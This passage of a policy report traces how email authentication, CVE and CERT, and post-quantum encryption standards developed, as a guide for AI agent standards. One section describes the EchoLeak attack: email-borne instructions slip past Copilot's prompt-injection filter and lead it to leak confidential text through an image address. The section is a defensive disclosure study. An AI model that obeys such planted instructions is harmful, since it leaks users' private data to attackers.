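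The IETF closed its MARID working group on 22 September 2004, only partly because of patents. In the closing message, *IETF MARID Working Group to Close*, IETF area director Hardie (2004) wrote that participants had disagreed from the outset about what a domain should publish and how a receiver should check it, and that data from existing deployments had not shown any design to be clearly superior. Hardie recommended experiments with several designs instead. SPF became an experimental RFC in 2006, and DKIM became an RFC in 2007.

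This episode shows that large operators do not always decide. Microsoft and AOL ran two of the largest mail services in the world, and for a time both wanted Sender ID. They could not make it a standard while the developers of the mail software everyone else used refused to include it.

A private agreement worked sooner. PayPal, a frequent target of forgers, began working with Yahoo in 2006. In 2007 Yahoo started using SPF and DomainKeys, a forerunner of DKIM, to block forged PayPal mail. Yahoo could do this safely because it knew what genuine PayPal mail looked like. But if every bank needed such an agreement with every mailbox provider, there would soon be too many to manage.

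DMARC made the private promise public, so any provider could look it up. According to the DMARC group's *History*, work began in 2010, and the group published the specification on 30 January 2012. The founders included receivers such as Gmail, Hotmail, Yahoo and AOL, and senders such as PayPal, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase. dmarcian estimates that DMARC covered about 60% of the world's consumer inboxes by the end of 2012. But even in 2017, few domain owners had published a record for providers to check. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found that only 4.6% of the million most popular domains had a valid DMARC record that year.

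### Why early adopters gain little

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models a security technology whose benefit to each user, *B(x)*, grows with the share of others who have adopted it, *x*. A user adopts only when *B(x)* exceeds the cost of adopting, *c*. At the start *x* is close to zero, so everyone may wait for the others, even if all of them would be better off adopting together. The tipping point is the share above which *B(x)* exceeds *c* and adoption can continue without help.

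Authentication has an additional problem when only some people have adopted it. Say Bob has adopted it and receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but it may well be genuine if she doesn't sign. Unless Bob knows which senders sign all their mail, he must either accept forgeries or reject mail from everyone who hasn't adopted authentication.

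Suppose 101 companies all exchange mail. Adopting email authentication costs each company $3,000 a year and brings it $100 a year for every other company that has also adopted it. If all of them adopt it, each gains $10,000 and comes out $7,000 ahead. But the first adopter loses $3,000, and joining doesn't pay until 31 others have done so.

Now suppose an adopter has to reject all unsigned mail to get any benefit, and loses $200 for each non-adopter whose genuine mail it throws away. If *k* other companies have adopted, its yearly result in dollars is

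100*k* − 3,000 − 200(100 − *k*).

This becomes positive only when *k* reaches 77, so the tipping point has moved from under a third of the companies to over three-quarters.

Ozment and Schechter suggested that domains could publish a statement, protected by DNSSEC (a system of signed DNS records), that they authenticate their mail. Bob could then reject unsigned mail from those domains and still accept it from others. DMARC does much the same through ordinary DNS. In the example, it removes the $200 loss and lowers the threshold back to 31, but the first company still has no reason to start.

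That reason can come from a mandate, which is one of the paper's remedies, along with subsidies and coordinated adoption. If a large mailbox provider refuses mail from non-adopters, and that would cost a company $4,000 a year, adopting pays even for the first company. But if the provider accepts a bare DNS record that costs $50 as adoption, a company can avoid the $4,000 loss without ever spending the $3,000.

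*Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) found a similar deadlock in practice. Administrators worried most that the protocols would reject legitimate mail, including their own. The study concluded that adoption needed an outside incentive, possibly from policymakers or major email providers.

### From a federal order to the sender rules

The United States government acted first, ordering its civilian federal agencies in 2017 to adopt SPF, DKIM and DMARC within a year and to move to a reject policy. DMARC use among the agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a comparison of national rules. No voluntary campaign came near that speed. But the agencies all answer to one government, so they are much easier to direct than the world's domain owners.

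In 2022 Google began to require some form of authentication for mail to Gmail addresses. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reported that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching users then fell by 75%. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules for bulk senders, which Google defined as those sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses (SiliconANGLE, 2023). They would need SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record. Länge and colleagues date the DMARC requirement to February 2024 at Yahoo and June 2024 at Google, and Microsoft's similar rule to May 2025. All three companies accept a DMARC policy of "none", although Microsoft recommends "reject".

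Google later reported a further 65% drop in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, and 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. If both figures describe the same comparison, the total fell from roughly 408 billion to 143 billion. Google is reporting on its own policy, and Valimail profits from that policy, but a drop this large is hard to dismiss. The figures don't measure the number of victims, however, and unauthenticated mail also falls when spammers publish SPF records for their own domains.

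The formal standard came last. DMARC had been an informational RFC since 2015, a status that carries no endorsement as a standard. On 20 May 2026 the IETF published a revision as three standards-track RFCs, after work that began in earnest in 2019, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). One change removes a setting that let domain owners apply a policy to only a percentage of their mail. Senders had by then spent two years complying with Google's rule, so DMARC's formal status evidently mattered less to them than whether Gmail would deliver their mail.

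| Date | What happened | When | Years since 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious harm | No clear first case; forgery was already common | By 2003 | 0 |
| First specification | First SPF draft | 2003 | 0 |
| Common specification | DMARC | January 2012 | 9 |
| First requirement with a penalty | Gmail requires some authentication | 2022 | 19 |
| Use by a majority | DMARC records on most of the 100,000 most popular domains | By April 2025 | 22 |

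The table starts in 2003 because no better date was available, so the true intervals are longer. It also leaves out the federal order, which covered only one government's agencies. DMARC was a reactive standard under any reasonable choice of start date, since Yahoo was already blocking forged PayPal mail five years before DMARC appeared.

The ten years between DMARC and Gmail's first requirement are hard to explain on this view, because Gmail had helped write the specification and had the power to require it. The Ozment and Schechter model suggests that Gmail waited because refusing unauthenticated mail while most senders didn't authenticate would have blocked genuine messages to its own users. By 2017, 53.8% of popular domains with mail servers had an SPF record, according to *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, and each further adopter reduced the amount of genuine mail that Gmail would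 block. If this explanation is right, large operators tend to finish an adoption that others have already advanced, and the view overstates their role by crediting them with all of it.

### Records without protection

Counts of DMARC adoption vary widely, mostly because they sample different domains. The 2017 figures cover the million most popular sites as ranked by Alexa, a web-traffic company. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) examined registered domain names in general, many of which probably never send mail. Länge and colleagues scanned the 100,000 most popular domains every day from April to December 2025. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers 5.5 million domains. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) uses daily snapshots of the top million, and *The State of DMARC 2026* (Chenard, 2026) covers 99,310 of the top 100,000.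 DMARCguard and Chenard's company both sell email security, but anyone can repeat their counts from public records.

| When | Sample | With a DMARC record | Requesting quarantine or rejection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Top 1 million | 4.6% | 1.0% | *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* |
| 2022 | Registered domains generally | 3% | 1.5% | *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* |
| April 2025 | Top 100,000 | 55.6% | 25.8% | Länge and colleagues |
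| February 2026 | 5.5 million domains | 30.4% | 12.8% | DMARCguard |
| July 2026 | Top 1 million | 45.8% | 21.5% | Berezin |
| August 2026 | Top 100,000 | 58.1% | 37.2% | Chenard |

The fairest comparison over time is between the two samples of a million domains, though they come from different popularity lists. Between 2017 and July 2026, the share with a record rose tenfold, and the share with a policy that could stop a forgery rose from about 1% to just over 21%. Much of the apparent jump in enforcement between the two counts of the top 100,000, taken sixteen months apart, may come from different definitions. Länge and colleagues exclude domains whose policy leaves a gap, such as an exemption for subdomains that would let an attacker write as john@support.bank.example.

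More than half of the domains with a DMARC record in Berezin's July snapshot did not enforce a full policy. The most common record, on 58,064 domains, contained only the version label and the policy "none". Another 32,682 domains had the same record without its final semicolon. Together these made up about a fifth of all the DMARC records in the sample, and they included no request for the reports that would alert the owner to forgeries. Berezin, who runs email measurement at a marketing firm, sees a jump in adoption when the 2024 rules took effect. He argues that the rules required only that a record exist, and that many owners did no more than that.

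This is the $50 record from the example. The federal order required rejection, while the sender rules required only a record, and those covered by each largely did what was required. A large operator can therefore get millions of domains to change their settings, but the resulting protection depends on how much the operator requires.

Berezin's "plateau" refers to the share of domains with DMARC records that enforce them, which fell by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. That share can fall even while the number of enforcing domains grows, if many new domains adopt weak policies. DMARC Report (2026) cites a count by the vendor EasyDMARC in which the number of enforcing domains rose from 233,249 in 2023 to 411,935 in early 2026. Some owners also start with "none" on purpose. Herr and Levine advise using it for at least a month before moving a domain with ordinary users to a stricter policy.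 Among the domains that Länge and colleagues saw move to full rejection with reports, the most common previous setting was "none" with reports.

Email authentication looks much better when measured by messages than by domains. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that about 89% of the mail in Cloudflare's data passed DMARC in the third quarter of 2026, probably because a few large senders account for most mail. By the definition used here, some form of authentication is probably settled among bulk senders, but a DMARC policy that blocks forgeries is not. A high pass rate also does little to protect Maria if her bank is among the exceptions, since forgers can pick whichever domain has no policy.

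### What a verified sender does not prove

A criminal who cannot use bank.example can register bank-example.example, set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it correctly, and pass every check. He can also write "Your Bank" in the display name, the free text that many mail programs show more prominently than the address. Herr and Levine say both tricks are outside DMARC's scope. Authentication also doesn't help when an intruder has broken into a genuine account, because the bank's own servers then sign the fraudulent mail.

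A DMARC pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of its name, and spammers can do this for domains they own. In Cloudflare's data, the share of mail that passed DMARC was almost the same in September 2025 (87.38%) and January 2026 (87.56%), while the share Cloudflare classed as malicious rose from 5.05% to 12.44%. Two months are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the malicious share can more than double without a fall in the pass rate.

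Authentication still helps a provider fight spam, though indirectly. Once forgers cannot use a domain's name, the provider can judge the domain by its own past mail, and a spammer who ruins one domain's reputation has to build up another. This makes spam harder to send, but filters still have to do most of the work they did before.

### The burden on small senders

Critics of letting large operators decide point out that small ones have no say. In 2016, 44.6% of the popular domains that receive mail ran their own mail server. By July 2026 only 22.4% did, according to Berezin, and Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 together received mail for 38.6%. He argues that the remaining independents have delivery problems because email is now set up to suit two companies. One of his readers, Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for his family, wrote that Google usually marks his mail as spam and that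 Hotmail has him on a block list for reasons he doesn't know. He has considered a quarantine policy but fears it would make things worse.

The reply is that people like Kamath have to do little to comply. Google requires small senders to have SPF or DKIM, but it doesn't require both, and it doesn't require a DMARC record. Even for bulk senders, Google promises gradual enforcement in its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, with error codes that identify what is wrong. Mailgun, which sells email delivery, found that 36.9% of the senders it surveyed were not familiar with the 2024 rules, and observed that many low-volume senders had little to update. However, the line between small and bulk senders is less firm than it looks. Yahoo's Marcel Becker advised senders not to focus on a number, because any organisation that regularly sends mass messages should consider itself a bulk sender.

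The rules are also unlikely to have caused most of the concentration. Jukka Ruohonen, another of Berezin's readers, found that about 24% of popular domains used Google or Microsoft for incoming mail in November 2019, well before Gmail required anything. Kamath's complaint is mainly about spam filters and block lists, whose criteria he cannot see. A published requirement for an SPF record is far easier to meet than a secret reputation score. The appeals process is harder to defend. Berezin pointed Kamath to Microsoft's form for getting off its list, but warned that applicants sometimes receive a canned reply or none at all. Someone running a family mail server also has no contract with Microsoft or Google, whereas Michaels could at least argue with a bank over encrypted card data.

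## The view that shared names and reporting come first: CERT and CVE

On the third view, people need a common way to name, report and count failures before anyone can sensibly require others to prevent them. Visa could fine a shop for a missed assessment, and Gmail could refuse a message that failed its checks, because everyone could tell what counted as a failure. Software flaws are harder to identify. A single product may contain thousands of them, and two people discussing the same flaw may not realise it. For AI agents, the first standards to settle would then be identifiers for flaws and channels for reporting them, with rules on how to build an agent coming later.

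CERT and CVE had separate origins, though popular accounts tend to merge them. CERT, an emergency response team, was formed after an attack paralysed thousands of computers. CVE, the public list of known flaws, grew out of an office problem with incompatible security products.

### The Morris worm and CERT

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the internet. It guessed weak passwords and exploited flaws in two common network programs. It often infected the same machine repeatedly, slowing it to a standstill. It is usually estimated to have reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time, though that figure began as a rough guess.

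Administrators trying to share information depended on the network that the worm had clogged, and some sites had disconnected for safety. A friend of Morris posted instructions for stopping the worm, but they arrived too late to help. Within weeks DARPA, the US defence research agency, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT took reports from anyone, put people who found flaws in touch with the software's makers, and issued public advisories.

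This is about as fast as an institution can follow an incident. But DARPA needed only one budget and one university to create CERT, which had no power to make software companies do anything. Its speed is therefore weak evidence of how long thousands of firms take to agree on a rule and obey it.

### Three names for one flaw

CVE came a decade later from MITRE, a non-profit company that does technical work for the US government. MITRE protected its own network with several vendors' scanners, which search computers for known flaws, and intrusion detection systems, which watch for attacks. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) describes their attempt to combine the results in one database. They struggled because each product had its own list of flaws and its own names for them.

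Before CVE, the same flaw could have several names. One example was a 1991 flaw in the Network File System (NFS), which lets computers share files. Each shared file has an identifier called a handle, and an outsider who guessed it could access the file without permission. A scanner called CyberCop listed the flaw as "NFS file handle guessing check", while the X-Force database called it "nfs-guess". CERT covered it, along with other flaws, in an advisory titled "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". People could tell that all three referred to the same flaw only by reading the descriptions, which could be long or vague.

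Counting flaws was no easier. CyberCop made 13 checks for NFS problems, and its documentation cited the same six CERT advisories for each one. X-Force returned 20 entries on NFS, and a third database returned four. A customer couldn't tell whether CyberCop had missed seven flaws that X-Force knew about or had divided the same flaws differently.

Translating directly between every pair of *n* databases takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables, so ten databases need 45, and an eleventh adds ten more. If each database instead links its entries to one shared list, ten databases need ten tables and an eleventh adds one. Mann and Christey accepted that this would lose some precision, since two entries that each roughly match an item on the list may not match each other exactly.

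Other researchers were trying to build a taxonomy, a scheme for sorting flaws into types. Mann and Christey thought this was worthwhile but did not want to wait for it. A taxonomy requires people to agree on what a vulnerability is, and people disagreed. A scanner's maker thought of it as something to probe for, an intrusion detection company thought of it as a pattern of attack, and a theorist might think of it as a programming mistake. Mann and Christey had given up, even inside MITRE, on recording precisely which operating systems each flaw affected. They proposed that an entry should have only a unique name and a short description. They cited a precedent from chemistry, where Lavoisier and his colleagues listed 33 elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged them in his periodic table.

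The list also had to be free to copy and under neutral control, because some of the most complete databases were copyrighted. Security companies had their own reasons to want the list. *25 Years of CVE*, a Shostack + Friends Blog post by an attendee of the January 1999 workshop where Mann and Christey presented their idea, recalls that the writer's start-up was losing a lot of time and money because there were no identifiers.

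*The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) reports that MITRE had a draft list of 663 flaws by 28 April. MITRE compiled it from sources including the lists of six scanners, an intrusion detection system and a well-known hacker site. The draft was immediately useful because it showed that the hacker site had attack scripts for flaws the security tools did not cover. A board of 19 members then reviewed the entries. When MITRE opened the list to the public in September 1999, it had 321 entries, fewer than half as many as the draft.

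| Date | What happened | When | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious harm | No triggering incident; the cost was wasted labour and unnoticed gaps | Before 1999 | – |
| First specification | Mann and Christey's paper | January 1999 | 0 |
| Common specification | Public CVE list | September 1999 | 8 months |
| First requirement with a penalty | A US military agency requires security products that use CVE identifiers | June 2004 | 5 years |
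| Use by a majority | No full count; 29 organisations had declared 43 products compatible | December 2000 | 2 years |

The later dates come from the CVE programme's *History*. In 2004 the only penalty was the loss of a military sale, and by then many vendors had adopted the identifiers voluntarily. A company with two security products could benefit from CVE as soon as both used its identifiers, whereas an early adopter of email authentication gained almost nothing until many others joined.

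CVE is therefore poor evidence that standards arrive only after a disaster. It addresses confusion about flaws but does not fix them, so the labels "reactive" and "proactive" hardly apply to it. It was also not the first list of its kind. Jericho's *“The History of CVE” and A Couple of Objections* traces vulnerability databases back to one from 1973 for the Multics operating system. CVE added a set of names that rival databases could share.

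### From a private report to a public notice

Suppose Ana, a security researcher, discovers that a hotel booking program lets any guest read other guests' reservations. She writes privately to the program's maker, explaining how to reproduce the problem. If the maker ignores her, she can go to the coordinators at Carnegie Mellon, who run VINCE, an online platform where finders and makers can work on a case together. The maker confirms the flaw and starts on a patch. A CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation authorised to assign CVE identifiers, reserves one for the flaw without revealing any details.

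On an agreed day, the maker releases the patch and a security notice, and the CVE entry becomes public. NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which is built on the CVE list, may add a severity score and a list of affected versions. Scanners can then warn every hotel that still runs a vulnerable version. This procedure, called coordinated disclosure, is weakest right after publication, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and use it against hotels that haven't installed the update.

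Finders and makers have argued for decades over how long the private stage should last. At first, CERT generally waited for a patch before publishing anything, and researchers complained that makers could leave their reports unanswered for months. From 1993, many of these researchers published full details of flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq. In 2000, CERT adopted a default limit of 45 days, after which it would publish whether or not a patch existed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set its limit at 90 days in 2014. A few months later, it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait.

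Software makers argue that a rigid disclosure deadline exposes customers to attack for the sake of a principle. Finders reply that a maker with no deadline has little reason to hurry, since customers can't complain about a flaw they have never heard of. The evidence favours the finders on speed: Ashish Arora and three colleagues reported in 2010 that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This doesn't establish whether customers were safer, because attackers learned of the flaws too.

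MITRE could not number every flaw itself, so the programme authorised more and more organisations to do so, including many software makers. There were over 400 numbering authorities in 2024 and over 460 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek (2025). *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) put the number above 530 in August 2026. This arrangement gives the work to organisations that know the software, but it also lets a maker write the public description of its own mistake. Card assessors have a similar conflict of interest, because the merchant they assess chooses and pays them.

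### Legal duties built on the list

Shared names eventually made it possible to order fixes for particular flaws. In 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, each identified by its CVE number, and directed federal agencies to fix them by set dates. The catalogue had 1,685 entries by late August 2026. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* noted that the order set no penalty for missing a deadline.

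On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a new directive, which ExecutiveGov reported "supersedes and revokes" the old one. Deadlines now depend on whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. A flaw that meets all four criteria must be fixed within three days, and the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next routine upgrade. Tod Beardsley, a former head of the catalogue, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could keep to a three-day limit.

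His doubts are understandable. According to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a complete fix rose to 43 days. These flaws all had names and a public warning that criminals were using them, and most had patches. Common names let CISA specify what to fix first, but organisations still needed the staff to fix it.

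The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, because it applies to private manufacturers. Its duty to report exploited vulnerabilities, which began in September 2026, also covers products already on the market. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for manufacturers that neglect this duty, but only from 11 December 2027, so the reporting deadlines apply for fifteen months before the Act's fines do. In the United States, Senators Warner and Lankford introduced a narrower bill in 2025 that would require federal contractors to set up a way to receive reports of flaws (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Lankford Introduce Legislation to Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity Measures*, 2025).

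The order of events fits the third view, since shared names for flaws came in 1999, deadlines for fixing particular flaws in 2021 and a general reporting duty in 2026. But the 22 years between the names and the deadlines suggest that names are at most a precondition, and they are not always necessary. In August 2000, Visa issued ten rules that required merchants both to report lost card data and to install firewalls. It did not need a shared list of the ways a shop could fail first, because it was protecting a single kind of data in systems that did similar work. The view is more convincing for general software, where no list of rules can anticipate every mistake.

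### Money, volume and control

A shared list helps everyone who uses it, whether or not they pay for it, and the US government has paid for CVE for most of its history. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the programme would soon lapse. CISA extended the contract the night before it ran out, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The extension lasted 11 months, Government Technology reported, and some of the programme's supporters launched a non-profit CVE Foundation in case the government withdrew.

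By March 2026 CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the CVE contract. Brumfield (2026) wrote in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* that the programme appeared to have a protected line in CISA's budget, although even CVE board members could not see the terms. CVE is used worldwide, yet it had come within hours of losing its funding because one agency was slow to renew a contract. This is a concern for anyone who wants to build other standards on it.

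The number of flaws has become a bigger problem for the programme than money. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that the programme published more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-September. That is about 260 a day, so the programme adds as many entries every thirty hours or so as the entire list held at its launch. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, cited a forecast of 96,000 for the year and attributed the growth to researchers who use AI to find flaws. Much of the increase may reflect old mistakes that nobody had time to look for, so a larger count does not mean that software is getting worse.

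CISA published a plan on 23 September to improve the quality of records. It covers governance, participation, the programme's data systems and the content of the records. The critics Starks interviewed supported the aims but found the plan thin. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck said that CISA could already calculate many of the proposed measures of success but wasn't publishing them. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, complained that a large and growing share of new records do not identify the affected software in machine-readable form.

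Alrich's complaint stems from the decision in 1999 to give each entry only a name and a short description. That was enough when a specialist could read every new entry. Nobody can read 260 a day, and a scanner can't reliably match a flaw to a product from a sentence of prose. Mann and Christey were probably right to leave out the details a scanner needs, since they might never have got agreement otherwise, but this left other organisations to add them.

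The US government's other response is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI systems find. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created it, and officials launched it on 14 July. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle takes in reports, checks them, removes duplicates and sends the results to makers through VINCE. It also tries to stop several organisations from scanning the same software at once. Duplicates matter because ten companies using similar AI models on the same free software library may all report the same flaw in different words. This is the three-names problem on a larger scale than Mann and Christey faced.

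The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". But participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out that it mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything. At the launch, the government had not said which agency would run it day to day. It also had not said how it would protect the data, a serious omission because a store of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to an attacker. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* concluded that success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the promises overblown but thought it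 could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Some members of Congress have proposed putting CVE into law. According to an analysis for runZero by Beardsley (2026), a CVE board member, the proposal would make CISA the programme's formal operator in place of MITRE, let unspent money carry over from year to year, and replace a board of 21 full members and three liaisons with one of at most 15. CISA's director would appoint the rotating members but could remove them only for specified causes. Beardsley liked much of the proposal, including a board with real authority to demand better records. His main worry was that other countries might respond to explicit US control by numbering flaws themselves, which would bring back the confusion CVE was meant to end. The EU had already opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025.

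The proposal was an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to runZero, the House Rules Committee approved a rule on 29 June 2026 that would have let the House consider it. The full House rejected that rule the next day, so members never debated or voted on the amendment. In August DiMolfetta reported that officials saw a risk in rules that could limit the programme's ability to adapt.

### EchoLeak and the limits of a CVE number

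CVE has already handled one well-known attack on an AI assistant. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a person's email and documents. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about an attack they named EchoLeak, which steals that information. The attacker emails the victim instructions worded as if for a human reader, so Microsoft's prompt injection filter doesn't detect them. When the victim later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential files, follows the planted instructions, and puts some of the confidential text into the web address of an image. The victim's browser then tries to load the image, which sends the text to the attacker without the victim clicking on anything.

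Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers, published it as CVE-2025-32711 in June 2025, and said no customers had been affected. Coordinated disclosure worked much as it would have for the hotel program, except that customers had no patch to install and no version number to check. Ordinary mistakes in the software around a model fit the CVE system even better. In July 2025, for example, CVE-2025-6514 described a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects AI applications to remote MCP servers. A malicious server could use the flaw to run commands on the user's computer. Users could see from the entry that they needed version 0.1.16 or later.

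Microsoft repaired one route from an email to an attacker's server. The model still tended to obey planted text, as other language models do, and that tendency has no version number or patch. If the same planted sentence works against forty assistants built on one model, the CVE list could reasonably contain one entry, forty or none. Mann and Christey wanted entries more specific than "buffer overflow", which is a whole class of programming mistakes, and prompt injection is also a class. In November 2024, MITRE added prompt injection to its separate catalogue of weakness types as CWE-1427. Researchers can use that number to group related cases, but it doesn't help a buyer work out which assistant is safer.

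A CVE entry is also poorly suited to flaws that are a matter of degree. A version of the hotel program either has Ana's flaw or doesn't, but a planted instruction may succeed against an assistant in three attempts out of ten, and in one out of ten after the developer retrains the model. The retraining helps, but if an attacker sends twenty emails and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works falls only from 99.9% to 88%.

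CVE numbers also generally don't cover one customer's settings, such as careless permissions or exploitable configurations of login and identity systems. If Maria's employer lets its email assistant write to any inbox, a hijacked assistant can do great damage, but no CVE entry will record the mistake. Counts of CVE entries will therefore miss many of the weaknesses that matter most for agents.

Several researchers have proposed disclosure schemes that fit AI better. In 2024 Sven Cattell and colleagues suggested "coordinated flaw disclosure", in which developers would publish what a model is supposed to do and an independent panel would settle disputes over whether a reported behaviour counts as a flaw. Such disputes can arise because a model's developer can often say that an undesirable answer falls within normal variation. Makers of ordinary software have this defence less often. The maker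 of the hotel program, for example, could not plausibly claim that guests were supposed to read each other's bookings.

In March 2025 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a standard report form for AI flaws, legal protection for outsiders who test systems in good faith, and a centre to pass each report to every developer whose system might share the flaw. Such a centre would suit prompt injection well, because an attack written for one model often works on others. Gold Eagle does not fill this role, because it deals with flaws that AI finds in software and was not designed for flaws in how AI models behave.

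CVE spread easily because its numbers made security vendors' own products more useful, an advantage none of these schemes has. An AI developer that publishes a flaw in its model gives customers a reason to hesitate and may have no fix to offer them. Disclosure deadlines are also less useful when a flaw may have no fix. Ninety days is usually long enough to finish a patch, but if no patch is possible, publishing the flaw at the deadline may teach attackers a method that still works. Before describing the attack in public, a finder could reasonably warn the affected developers and give them time to block the routes by which data can leave, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

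## The view that standards can come before the harm: encryption and internet protocols

The card networks agreed on common rules after thieves had taken card numbers, and DMARC followed years of forged mail. The fourth view is that standards can come before the harm, because engineers can often foresee a weakness and agree on a fix before anyone loses much. Its supporters can point to encryption, where cryptographers have spent a decade preparing for quantum computers powerful enough to break current methods, though nobody has built one yet. If this view is right, good standards for AI agents could be in place before the first large theft, because researchers have known about prompt injection since 2022.

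A standard published before a harm does little to protect people if hardly anyone has adopted it by the time the harm comes. Each case below therefore has to meet two conditions: the standard was ready before the harm, and most of those it covers were already using it.

### Traffic recorded today

When Maria opens her clinic's website, her browser and the clinic's server agree on a secret key, then encrypt everything with it. Until recently, nearly all browsers used elliptic curves to agree on the key. Each side picks a private number, sends the other a public value computed from it, and combines its private number with the value it receives to get the same key. An eavesdropper sees the two public values, but an ordinary computer should take far too long to work out a private number from them. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum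 physics to do some calculations in far fewer steps, could work it out quickly.

The eavesdropper doesn't need that computer yet. He can store Maria's encrypted traffic now and read it when the machine exists, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the move to new encryption takes *y* years, and a suitable quantum computer is *z* years away, there is a problem whenever

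*x* + *y* > *z*.

Say Maria's medical records should stay private for 30 years, the clinic needs five years to upgrade, and the computer arrives in 20. Anything she sends today will be readable for the last ten of those 30 years. To avoid that, the clinic should have finished upgrading ten years ago.

*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a December 2026 advisory in which the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information". This makes the date of first harm hard to determine, because someone has probably copied the data already, but the damage comes when they read it, and the victim may never find out. This report counts post-quantum encryption as proactive because nobody has recorded a case of such data being decrypted.

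### A contest to break the candidates

In December 2016 NIST invited cryptographers anywhere to submit algorithms that would withstand quantum computers. It accepted 69 submissions into the first round, published them, and encouraged everyone to attack them. After several rounds it published three standards on 13 August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures. The security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends on how hard it is to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is finding the grid point nearest to a given spot, which is easy in two dimensions but seems to be very hard in hundreds.

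The contest nearly kept an insecure algorithm. SIKE was attractive because its keys were small, and on 5 July 2022 NIST advanced it to a fourth round. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a theorem from 1997 that earlier analysts of SIKE had missed. In February, another attack had broken Rainbow, a finalist among the signature schemes, in a weekend on a laptop.

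Neither break seems to have hurt anyone. Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites, had tried SIKE on real connections in 2019. They always combined it with an elliptic curve, an arrangement engineers call a hybrid, so an attacker would have had to break both.

If NIST's contest had taken less than eight years, it might have made SIKE a standard, because SIKE withstood more than four years of public scrutiny before it was broken. That should also limit confidence in the algorithms NIST chose. ML-KEM has lasted longer than SIKE did, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that it is secure.

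AI systems now take part in the attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that its model Claude Mythos Preview had substantially weakened HAWK, a signature scheme. The work took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK was still a candidate in a later NIST process, so no users had to replace it. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that such an attack is very easy to check. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the keys.

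### Whether the 2026 findings touch the chosen algorithms

Two sets of results from AI laboratories caused alarm in late 2026 and were often confused with each other in rumours. One was a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models and published by Anthropic on 30 November, for attacking the kind of lattice that the new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use.

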